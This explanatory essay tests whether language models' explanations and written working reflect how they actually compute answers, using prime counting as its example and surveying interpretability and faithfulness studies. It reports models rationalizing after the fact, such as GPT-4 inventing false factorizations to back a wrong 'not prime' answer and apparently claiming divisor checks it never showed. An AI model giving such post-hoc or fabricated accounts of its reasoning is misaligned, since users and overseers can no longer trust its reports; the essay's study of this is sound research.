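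Even for a short prompt, the trace captures only a fraction of the computation, and some of what it shows may be a product of the tools. Interpreting the trace of a single prompt takes a few hours. The researchers also traced only the answer, so their account of where the explanation came from is a hypothesis. Other models may add differently. The digit groups that Baeumel and colleagues found in several open models are somewhat closer to the school method.

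### Reasons that come after the answer

An older study shows the same problem with primes. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues asked models whether each of 500 primes was prime. GPT-4 wrongly answered no for 374 of them, and ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, did so for 339. Across all the paper's tasks, GPT-4 began about 96% of its replies with "Yes" or "No", before giving any reasons.

GPT-4 then gave false factorizations as its reasons. It claimed that 9,677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, that 10,733 equals 3 × 3,577, and that 9,791 equals 13 × 751. The last digits alone show that all three are wrong. For example, 13 × 745 must end in 5, not 7.

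Zhang and colleagues then opened a new conversation and asked whether each claimed factor divided the number. GPT-4 rejected its own false claim in 346 of the 374 cases, and ChatGPT in 125 of 339. Across this task and two others, on flight connections and US senators, GPT-4 rejected an average of 87% of its false claims and ChatGPT 67%.

Zhang and colleagues call this snowballing and attribute it to models learning to continue text coherently. Once a model has answered "No", a coherent continuation has to support that answer, so the model produces factors that it would reject if it saw them alone.

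The 87% probably overstates how well GPT-4 could recognize its mistakes. Since all 500 numbers were prime, the correct answer was "no" whenever GPT-4 was asked whether a proposed factor divided one of them. A model that tended to answer "no" would have rejected the factors without doing any division, and GPT-4 had just answered "no" to three-quarters of the questions about primes. A better test would include some true factors, such as 13 for 9,672.

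The order of events is stronger evidence, because whatever led GPT-4 to answer "no" happened before it wrote 13 × 745. It could have tested 13 internally and made a mistake, but the text alone is no reason to think so. The same applies to a model that answers 25 and then describes crossing out multiples of 2, 3, 5 and 7.

### How people explain themselves

People also give confident but wrong accounts of their own thinking. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson collected evidence that people often can't tell what influenced them.

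One of their examples is an experiment that the psychologist Maier published in 1931. Two cords hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and the task was to tie them together. One solution was to attach a weight to a cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and casually set a cord swinging. They typically found this solution within 45 seconds.

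When Maier asked people how they had got the idea, fewer than a third mentioned the moving cord, even after persistent questions. One of the others, a psychology professor, described imagining monkeys swinging from trees. Maier also showed some people a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, before the useful one. They all credited the useless hint and denied that the useful one had helped.

In one of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, 52 shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

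Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their behaviour by working out what would plausibly have caused it. This often gives the right answer, because the real cause is often plausible. On this view, two people who add the same numbers might both report carrying the 1, even if only one of them did.

People who are asked how they remembered their mother's maiden name usually say that it just came to them. A model that had recalled π(100) from memory could truthfully give the same kind of answer.

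Nisbett and Wilson chose their situations expecting people to be wrong, so their studies can't show how often people are wrong in general. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, used a task closer to prime counting. They had students add three three-digit numbers in their heads, column by column from the right, and report their thoughts while adding or afterwards.

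Thinking aloud lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points, so reporting changed the work. Students who thought aloud made an average of 10.1 statements per problem. Students who reported afterwards made 7.6 when they could see only their answer, which suggests forgetting, and 13.3 when they could see the original problem. Russo and colleagues suspected that the students who could see the problem were partly reconstructing the sum from its numbers rather than remembering what they had done.

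A language model that explains its answer in the same conversation can still read the original problem. If it knows the sieve, it can write out every step correctly for N = 100 even if it used none of them to get its answer.

A model asked in the same conversation how it got 25 might be able to answer accurately, because its later forward passes can still use the internal values that led to that number. Those values aren't available in a new conversation. Experiments can test whether models use them when explaining their answers.

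### Explanations that help to predict

One way to judge a model's explanation without looking inside the model is to check whether it helps someone predict the model's other answers. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested explanations from 18 models in this way. The models came from five families and included versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. They answered questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee is likely to leave.

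1. A model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The researchers choose a similar question from the same data, which differs in one or two details, such as the patient's age.
3. Another model predicts how the first will answer the new question, once without seeing the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model answers the new question, which shows whether each prediction was right.

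Mayne and colleagues used 7,000 such pairs of questions and five predicting models. They measured what share of the possible improvement the explanations provided:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 84%, for instance, they add 4 of the 20 points available, a gain of 20%. Every model's explanations helped on average, with gains ranging from 11% to 37%. Accuracy itself rose by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points.

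Some explanations misled the predictors. For 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that the numbers of deaths were equal and that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

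Mayne and colleagues also tested whether a model's own explanation has any advantage over another plausible one. They replaced it with an explanation from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Gain from the model's own explanation | Gain from another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
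| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The model's own explanation was better than another model's in every family, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But another model's explanation still provided about nine-tenths of the gain, so most of an explanation's predictive value doesn't depend on self-knowledge.

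Predicting a model's answers is also a weaker standard for an explanation than describing its process. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it carries the 1 implies that it will answer 83 when asked for 47 + 36. The model may well give that answer, but it could still compute it by the two parallel paths. Likewise, an explanation based on the sieve predicts the same prime counts as one based on trial division.

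Two other studies from 2026 were less encouraging. In one, *Necessary or Sufficient?*, models listed the three factors they said mattered most to a decision. The researchers then changed the input to see which factors affected the output. The models' rankings partly agreed with the results, but their top three were not reliably the three strongest factors.

In *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026) asked whether a model's explanation contains enough information to account for its output. They had each model generate other inputs that fitted its explanation, and used them to measure how much the explanation left out. Suppose a model explains that 91 is composite "because it is odd and large". That description also fits 97, which is prime, so it can't fully account for the answer. Nguyen and colleagues found that explanations were generally insufficient,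 and that those from larger or more accurate models were only slightly better.

These results are compatible with those of Mayne and colleagues, because an explanation can improve predictions and still omit most of what determined the answer. The best explanations in their study corrected only about a third of the predictors' mistakes.

### Training a model to describe itself

If models learn to explain themselves by imitating people, one remedy is to train them on correct explanations of their own behaviour. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this with open models in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They ran experiments on a model, then trained a copy of it to predict the results.

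In one experiment, researchers added a hint such as "Hint: A" to a multiple-choice question and recorded whether the model's answer changed when they removed it, and what the new answer was. In another, they used activation patching, replacing some of the model's internal values for "Paris is the capital of" with values from a sentence about Rome. The table gives the share of cases in which each explainer correctly described the effect on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B model.

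| Explainer | Effect of removing a hint | Effect of patching |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B without this training | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Trained copy of Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with the same training | 58.1% | 54.1% |

Without training, Qwen3-8B rarely predicted that removing the hint would change its answer, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that removing it changed the answer about half the time. Training improved the predictions a great deal, and the copy of Qwen did better than Llama. This suggests that a model can use something about its own workings to explain itself, though Llama's scores show that a different model can learn much of the same information.

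A trained model could still be reciting what it learned about an earlier version of itself. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training Qwen3-8B on explanations of its original behaviour, while also training it to keep behaving much as before. Its behaviour still shifted a little, so on some questions the explanation it had learned no longer matched what it did.

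In those cases, the model's explanations matched its new behaviour 79% of the time for questions with hints, 82% for moral judgements of stories from Reddit, and 63% for decisions about whether to refuse a request. Without the training that held the model's behaviour steady, its explanations fitted the original model better.

Guo and colleagues found a possible reason by patching, which meant changing internal values at many points in the network and measuring the effect on both the answer and the explanation. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model whose behaviour they had not held steady. The trained model therefore seems to use some of the same internal values to answer and to explain, as it would have to if its explanation were a real report.

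In another experiment, the effect appeared only when at least about 70% of the training explanations matched the model's behaviour at the time. Each model learned to explain only one kind of task, and Guo and colleagues leave open whether broader training would work as well.

Neither study trained a model to name the procedure it had used. Researchers can test whether a hint changed an answer by removing the hint from the input, but the question "How many primes are there up to 100?" has little in it to remove. They could train a model to predict the results of the proposed swaps on 91 and 97, but they would have to carry out many of those swaps first. Li and colleagues warn that when much depends on such explanations, people must check them by more rigorous methods.

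### Four questions about the sieve

People who ask a model about its method often mix up four questions. The table gives a way to ask each one.

| Question | Example | What a good reply shows |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model state the sieve? | "Describe the Sieve of Eratosthenes." | It has learned a description. |
| Can it run the sieve when told to? | "Sieve the numbers up to 137 and show each crossing." | It can follow the steps in writing. |
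| Can it report what it just did? | "How did you get 33?" | Very little, until tests support the reply. |
| Can it predict its own mistakes? | "If you had to answer at once, would you get π(1,013) right?" | It can judge how reliable its answers are. |

A model can succeed at any of these and fail at the others. ChatGPT gave Siddhartha Gadgil a fair description of the sieve and then wrote programs that weren't sieves. A model that writes out each step of the sieve when told to may still recall 33 when a user asks only for the count.

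A user can check whether naming the method changes an immediate answer by asking for the same set of counts twice, with only the number as the reply each time, and telling the model to use the sieve the second time. If the answers are the same both times, including the wrong ones, the instruction probably didn't change the method. The model may have used the sieve both times or neither time.

Predicting mistakes is the most separate of the four. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites 2022 research finding that models can often estimate how likely their answers are to be right, and later work in which models' reported confidence broke basic rules of probability. A model could predict its mistakes on primes fairly well just by being less confident about large N, so a tester should compare its predictions with that simple rule.

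Even a model that accurately predicts its answers may not know how it produces them. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained Qwen3-8B to begin its replies to 500 questions with randomly chosen words. The model could then answer "What will my first word likely be?", though it hadn't been trained on that question. It had learned to link each prompt with a word, and it used that link both to begin its reply and to predict how it would begin. Similarly, a model that links "primes up to 1,000" with 168 could correctly predict that it will answer 168 without being able to tell where the number came from.

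### How to question a model

A user can still learn something from a self-explanation by treating it as a hypothesis. The proposed method below assumes that the model answers immediately, without tools.

1. **Get the counts first.** Ask for π(N) for several values of N, in separate conversations and with the same wording. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that asking for an explanation can change the answer, and that removing a comma can too.
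2. **Ask in the same conversation.** After one of the answers, ask how the model got that number.
3. **Ask in a new conversation.** Describe the task and ask how the model would get the number if it had to reply at once. It has no record of the earlier answer here, so it can draw only on general knowledge and whatever it has learned about itself.
4. **Write down predictions.** Work out what each account implies for new values of N before seeing any more answers.
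5. **Test them separately.** Put each new question in its own conversation, several times. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) also insists on separate sessions, because a model that can see its explanation may answer in a way that fits it.
6. **Ask another model.** Show a different model the same questions and answers, ask it to explain them, and test its account in the same way.

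The new values of N should be ones for which the possible accounts lead to different predictions. Good choices are 157 (37 primes) and 1,013 (170 primes), together with the well-known value 1,000 (168 primes).

| The model's account | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| "I remembered the number." | 1,000 is right, and the other two are much less reliable. |
| "I started from a count I knew and added the later primes." | 1,013 is easier than 157. |
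| "I used the sieve." | 157 is easier than 1,013. |
| "I estimated it from a formula." | All three are close but often wrong, such as 39, 171 and 169 from N / (ln N − 1). |

The second and third accounts make opposite predictions about whether N = 157 or N = 1,013 is harder. A model that starts from the well-known count of 168 primes up to 1,000 needs to count only two more, 1,009 and 1,013. For 157, the nearest multiples of 100 are 100 and 200, and starting from the count at either means adding or subtracting at least nine primes. A sieve, however, makes 174 crossings for N = 157 and 1,431 for N = 1,013.

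If the model replies that it used the sieve but usually gets the count right for 1,013 and wrong for 157, its account is probably false for these questions, because a sieve should not do consistently better on the larger number. A few mistakes at 157 wouldn't be enough to reject the account, since a person who uses the sieve also makes mistakes.

If the predictions succeed, the account has passed a test that could have refuted it. But 157 would also be easier than 1,013 with trial division, so success can't show that the model used the sieve. If the other model's account predicts the new answers just as well, the test gives no evidence that the first model has special knowledge of itself, even if its account happens to be true.

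Researchers can also compare the accounts from the two kinds of conversation. If the model names the sieve both times, its reply after the answer may be a stock description rather than a report of what it did, though the description could still be true. If the replies differ, the one given in the same conversation as the answer might reflect the stored internal values or only the visible number 25, so it needs the same testing.

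Some interfaces let the user edit the model's earlier replies, which allows a version of Maier's useless hint. The user changes the model's 25 to 28 and asks how it got 28. If the model describes using a sieve to get 28, it is explaining an answer it never gave, so its account of how it got 25 deserves little trust. If it answers that the count should be 25, it may have recalled the correct number, so the correction isn't evidence that it has access to its earlier computation.

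Asking the model several times how it got the answer can reveal a false explanation even when every count is right. When the model answers immediately, the same prompt leads to almost exactly the same computation each time, because randomness enters mainly when the software picks a token from the model's scores. So if the model attributes its answer of 25 to the sieve in one conversation, to memory in another and to trial division in a third, most of those explanations must be wrong or incomplete.

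## Whether written working is the real computation

Working that a model writes before its answer can affect that answer, unlike an explanation written afterwards. If the model has written down which numbers are crossed out, it can use that list when it counts the primes.

Written working need not produce the answer that follows it. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, give the example of a person who has to show the working for 4 + 7. The person may remember the answer and only then write down the steps, which justify the answer but didn't produce it. Someone who finds a page of crossed-out numbers followed by the answer 25 therefore has to check both that the page contains a sieve and that the count came from it.

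### What a written sieve has to contain

A model might write, "I cross out the multiples of 2, 3, 5 and 7, which leaves 25 primes." This correctly describes which primes to use and where to stop when sieving the numbers up to 100, but it doesn't carry out the sieve. It lists none of the crossed-out numbers, so if the model computed whether 49 or 91 is prime, it did so inside its layers.

A written sieve for N = 100 needs four things:

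- **The crossings.** For 7, these are 49, 56, 63, 70, 77, 84, 91 and 98. A model that writes only 49, 77 and 91 is still sieving if its earlier lines have already removed the other five. A model that writes a remainder for every number is doing trial division.
- **A reason to stop.** The next prime is 11, and 11 × 11 is more than 100.
- **The survivors.** The list must match the crossings above it.
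- **A count of that list.** Numbering the survivors is the clearest way to show this.

Even a complete page for N = 100 could come from memory, so a page for N = 137 is better evidence.

### GPT-4 on 19,997

Chen and colleagues published several replies in which the March 2023 version of GPT-4 worked out whether a number was prime. Trial division is the natural way to test a single number, so none of these replies uses a sieve, but they raise the same problem.

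GPT-4 correctly called 19,997 prime in at least two replies. In one of them, it listed the 33 odd primes from 3 to 139, which are the right ones to check because the square root of 19,997 is about 141.4. It then said that none of them divides 19,997, but it didn't show any division. In their Normal Tech article, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that GPT-4 was only pretending to do the check.

The missing divisions don't prove that GPT-4 guessed, because a network could in principle test all 33 primes in parallel before writing its answer. But the same version of GPT-4 called almost all of Narayanan and Kapoor's composites prime, so a guess is much more likely. The reply shows that GPT-4 could state which divisors to check, but not that it checked them.

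In the other reply, GPT-4 wrote a quotient for each of the 33 primes, such as 19,997 ÷ 3 ≈ 6,665.67. The whole-number part is always right, but six quotients are wrong by more than 0.05. The last two columns of the table give the remainder implied by GPT-4's quotient and the true remainder.

| Divisor | GPT-4's quotient | Correct quotient | Implied remainder | Correct remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
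| 23 | 869.87 | 869.43 | 20 | 10 |
| 29 | 689.9 | 689.55 | 26 | 16 |
| 31 | 645.39 | 645.06 | 12 | 2 |
| 41 | 487.49 | 487.73 | 20 | 30 |
| 43 | 465.28 | 465.05 | 12 | 2 |
| 107 | 186.97 | 186.89 | 104 | 95 |

In five of the six, the remainder is wrong by exactly 10. A slip in one digit would cause this error, which would almost never appear in decimals invented to look plausible, so the mistakes are good evidence that GPT-4 was dividing, though not very reliably. It was partly luck that 19,997 didn't come out looking composite, since an error of 10 in the other direction when dividing by 23 would have given exactly 869.

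GPT-4 also adjusted its stopping point to the number. For 2,647, whose square root is about 51.4, it correctly stopped at 47. Stopping at 47 for 19,997 would still have given the right answer, but only by luck, because the same check would wrongly identify 19,939 (127 × 157) as prime.

GPT-4's reply about 4,323 shows why real written divisions aren't enough. It wrote 17 quotients, 16 of them with the right whole number. It wrote "with a remainder" after every one, including 4,323 ÷ 3 = 1,441 and 4,323 ÷ 11 = 393, which are both exact. It then concluded that 4,323 is prime.

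This conclusion follows from what GPT-4 had written, so the false remainders may have caused the wrong answer, or GPT-4 may have already favoured "prime" and written remainders to match. The line for 3 was the first of the 17, so GPT-4 wasn't copying the phrase from earlier lines. Narayanan and Kapoor would accept a written remainder for each prime as clear evidence of reasoning, and they call it a grey area when a model only asserts that each prime fails. The reply about 4,323 lies between the two, and reading it more closely won't show whether GPT-4 favoured "prime" before it wrote the remainders.

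### Altering, cutting and replacing the working

A tester can change the written working and see whether the answer changes too, which can help show whether the model uses that working. This requires a model that will continue from edited text, as open models can. The test proposed below applies this method to primes, and its numbers are predictions for a sieve that starts crossing out each prime's multiples at the prime's square.

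1. **Get a complete sieve.** Ask for the primes up to 137, and check that the working is sound and the answer is 33.
2. **Alter the marks.** Delete the crossings made by 7, and add 49, 77, 91, 119 and 133 to the list of survivors. Remove any running totals. Then have the model write only the final count.
3. **Cut the working short.** Go back to the original, end it after the crossings made by 5, and ask for the count at once.
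4. **Replace it with filler.** Put in a row of dots of about the same length, and ask again.
5. **Make a harmless change.** Reword a sentence without touching any numbers. If the count changes here too, the model is sensitive to any editing, and the other results mean little.

| Working the model sees | Count for N = 100 if it follows the working | Count for N = 137 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete sieve | 25 | 33 |
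| Multiples of 7 left in | 28 | 38 |
| Cut off after the multiples of 5 | 28 | 39 |
| Dots | No prediction | No prediction |

If the model answers 38 when the multiples of 7 are still in the list, its count depends on the list. If it answers 33 when it is given only dots in place of the working, it didn't need the contents of the working, though it may still have needed the length. Kang and colleagues cite 2024 work by Pfau, Merrill and Bowman finding that longer outputs may help partly by allowing extra computation.

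An exact prediction matters because almost any damage to the text could make a model count less accurately. An answer of 36 would show that the edit had some effect, but not that the model had counted the altered list. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) likewise makes changes with a known target answer and checks whether the model switches to that answer.

Testers can also examine one step at a time. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) makes small random changes to the numbers in a step, has the model answer early, and compares the result with its answer after the full working. It calls a step "true-thinking" if the model relies on it and "decorative" if it has little effect on the answer. In a written sieve, the list of survivors might be true-thinking and a closing remark about double-checking decorative.

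Whether a model relies on its written working probably depends on how hard the question is. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, altered one step of a model's working, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. They tested three small open models on school mathematics, general knowledge and harder reasoning problems. A model tended to ignore the altered step on tasks that were easy for it, but followed the error on hard ones. A model might therefore ignore its written sieve for N = 100 and depend on it for N = 137, so a result for one N may not hold for another.

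Jia and Mu also distinguish working that affects the answer from working that describes the computation inside the network. A count of 38 would be evidence only that the working affects the answer, because the model could have used the list of survivors without having produced it by stepping through multiples.

### Sums worked out one step at a time

Some of the best evidence that models compute as they write comes from short chains of arithmetic. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) gave nine open models problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". The models came from the Qwen, Yi, Llama and Mistral families and had 3 to 34 billion weights. Three worked examples showed them how to copy the equations, work out B = 5, put it into the equation for A, and get 6.

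The problems had five levels. They required one, two or three additions or subtractions, and one level included an equation irrelevant to the answer. Every value was a single digit.

To find out when a model had worked out each value, Kudo and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer at each position in the text. They tested the probes on sums that were not used in training. In the two-step problem above, before the working began, the probes for Qwen2.5 7B could read B only 50.5% of the time and A 17.9% of the time. Probes for several other models read A correctly 17.8% of the time, which suggests that those probes were guessing the most common digit. During the working, accuracy for both values rose to nearly 100%, typically a few tokens before the model wrote the value down.

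In Qwen2.5 7B, probes for the irrelevant value never exceeded 44%, so the model probably didn't calculate numbers it didn't need.

Kudo and colleagues then used patching to test what the answer depended on. They took a problem whose answer was 6 and replaced the internal values for one equation, four layers at a time, with values from a problem whose answer was 7. Patches in the later part of the working often changed the answer to 7, but patches in the question had little effect. The 5 in "A = 1 + 5" depended on the line "B = 5" just before it, not on the earlier "B = 2 + 3". The model was apparently reusing the result it had written rather than adding 2 and 3 again.

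The main patching results are for Qwen2.5 7B. Results for the other models were broadly similar, although in some model families the question had a weak effect on the value of B. The worked examples also fixed the format, so the models weren't free to take shortcuts. When Kudo and colleagues had Qwen2.5 7B give A without writing B first, it was right 77.8% of the time, compared with 99.5% when it wrote only B and then A. It could often solve the problem without the working, but the probes suggest it didn't solve it in advance when it was going to write the steps.

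If models treat a written sieve in the same way, the count should depend on the final list of survivors and not on the earlier crossings. A tester who deletes the crossings for 7 but forgets to edit the final list would then still get the answer 33, and might wrongly conclude that the count did not depend on the written working.

### When the test changes the method

Kang and colleagues, at Brown University, found a more basic problem with altering the working. They studied how GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, adds two three-digit numbers. For 111 + 435, the working was 111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546. They put the working for 256 sums into this form and changed one number at a time. If the second 511 becomes 611, the next result should be 641.

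Averaged over five steps, the model followed the change only 39.3% of the time. Even when it just had to copy the finished total, it copied the altered total about half the time and otherwise gave the original.

This could mean that most of the working was for show. But further experiments, on the step that should give 541, suggest that altering the number had changed how the model got its result:

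- The working contains 511 twice. When the researchers changed only the second copy, the model followed the change 21.1% of the time. When they changed both, it did so every time.
- When the researchers made the model use attention patterns saved from unaltered sums, it followed the changed number 73.3% of the time. With patterns from other altered sums, the figure was 14.7%.

The model seems to have detected that the numbers disagreed and taken its result from elsewhere, such as the original question. It may rely on the written 511 much more in an ordinary run, where the numbers agree. Forcing its attention also interferes with the run, so 73.3% doesn't measure ordinary behavior. But the low figure for the second set of patterns shows that fixing the attention doesn't by itself make the model's result follow the change.

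Kang and colleagues also let the model continue freely after an alteration. They sorted 60 of the continuations by hand.

| What the model did next | Share |
|---|---|
| Pointed out the error and corrected it | 73.3% |
| Carried the error through to a wrong answer | 3.3% |
| Added a step that led back to the right answer | 10.0% |
| Reasoned with the error, then gave the right answer anyway | 13.3% |

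One continuation turned 252 + 175 into 252 + 500 − 325. It's hard to see why the model would subtract 325 unless it already had the total, 427, or could work it out without the written steps.

These results count against a common way of scoring such tests, which Lanham and colleagues introduced in 2023. They inserted a mistake in the model's working and measured how often it still reached its original answer, treating this as a sign that the working didn't matter. Kang and colleagues object that a model that corrects the mistake is using its working but still reaches the original answer.

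The Brown results conflict less with those of Kudo and colleagues than they might seem to. GPT-OSS-20B could probably add the numbers without written working, so it had another source for the answer. The method of intervention also matters. Kudo and colleagues replaced internal values and left the visible text alone. When Kang and colleagues patched internal values in the middle layers, their model followed the change more often than when they edited the text. They suggest that the model checks for inconsistencies in its early layers, and that a later patch bypasses this check.

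For the altered sieve, this makes 38 a more informative answer than 33, because a model that answers 38 has used the altered list. If the model answers 33, it may have recalled the count, or it may have read the list and left out 49 after identifying it as 7 × 7. If the model can write freely, its working may show such a correction. The tester can also make the change harder to notice by leaving only two composites in the list, 119 and 133, which look more like primes than 49 does. The count from the list should then be 35.

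### Why planted hints stopped working

Earlier researchers often tested written reasoning by adding a hint, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", to a multiple-choice question. If the model switched to B without mentioning the professor in its reasoning, the reasoning had left out something that affected the answer. According to Mayne, Kang and colleagues, Turpin and others made this method well known in 2023, and it uncovered many unfaithful explanations.

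The test works only if the hint changes the answer. Mayne and colleagues report that newer models stopped following such hints. Claude Opus 4 began to ignore them reliably, and Anthropic dropped the measure for Claude Sonnet 4.5, writing that it did "not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". If a model ignores the hint, its reasoning has no hidden influence to leave out. A low rate of unfaithful answers then shows that the model resists hints, but not that its reasoning is faithful in general.

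Suppose a user adds "A mathematician thinks there are 26 primes up to 100", and the model writes out a sieve and answers 25. The hint had no effect, so the user has learned nothing about whether the count came from the sieve.

Tests that alter a model's written working could become less informative. Mayne and colleagues expect models to do more of their reasoning in a single forward pass as they improve, so the written steps will affect the answer less often, even if they still describe the model's process accurately. They therefore prefer to test whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's other answers.

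### Sieves run as code

When a model writes a sieve program and runs it, the interpreter, the software that executes the program, crosses out the numbers. The Python program below is a genuine sieve.

```python
def count_primes(n):
    prime = [True] * (n + 1)
    for p in range(2, int(n ** 0.5) + 1):
        if prime[p]:
            for m in range(p * p, n + 1, p):
                prime[m] = False
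    return sum(prime[2:])
```

The fifth line makes the program a sieve, because m starts at the square of p and goes up in steps of p. If the program instead tested each number in the list for divisibility by p, as ChatGPT's program for Gadgil did, it would be using trial division and would return the same count. The user has to read the code to know which method it uses.

Reading the code can also reveal mistakes that a correct count doesn't. If the model leaves out the `+ 1` at the end of the third line, the program still returns 25 for N = 100. For N = 1,000 it returns 169 instead of 168, because it stops before 31 and leaves 961 (31 × 31) in the list.

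If a program that implements the sieve ran and returned the reported number, that is very good evidence about how the model and the interpreter together got the answer, because every step is in the program and anyone can run it again. It is much weaker evidence about the network. The model chose to use a program, wrote or recalled a correct one, and reported the result, but this doesn't show that it could carry out the sieve in its layers or in written working, or that it would get π(137) right without tools.

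The user should also check the log to confirm that the program ran. A model can write a program and then state a count without running it, in which case the count came from the network.

Even if the program ran, the model may not have used its output. A tester who controls the tools can check this by changing the output from 33 to 38 before the model reads it. If the model reports 38, it took the number from the output. If it reports 33, it had another source for the count, but it may have turned to that source only because 38 looked wrong.
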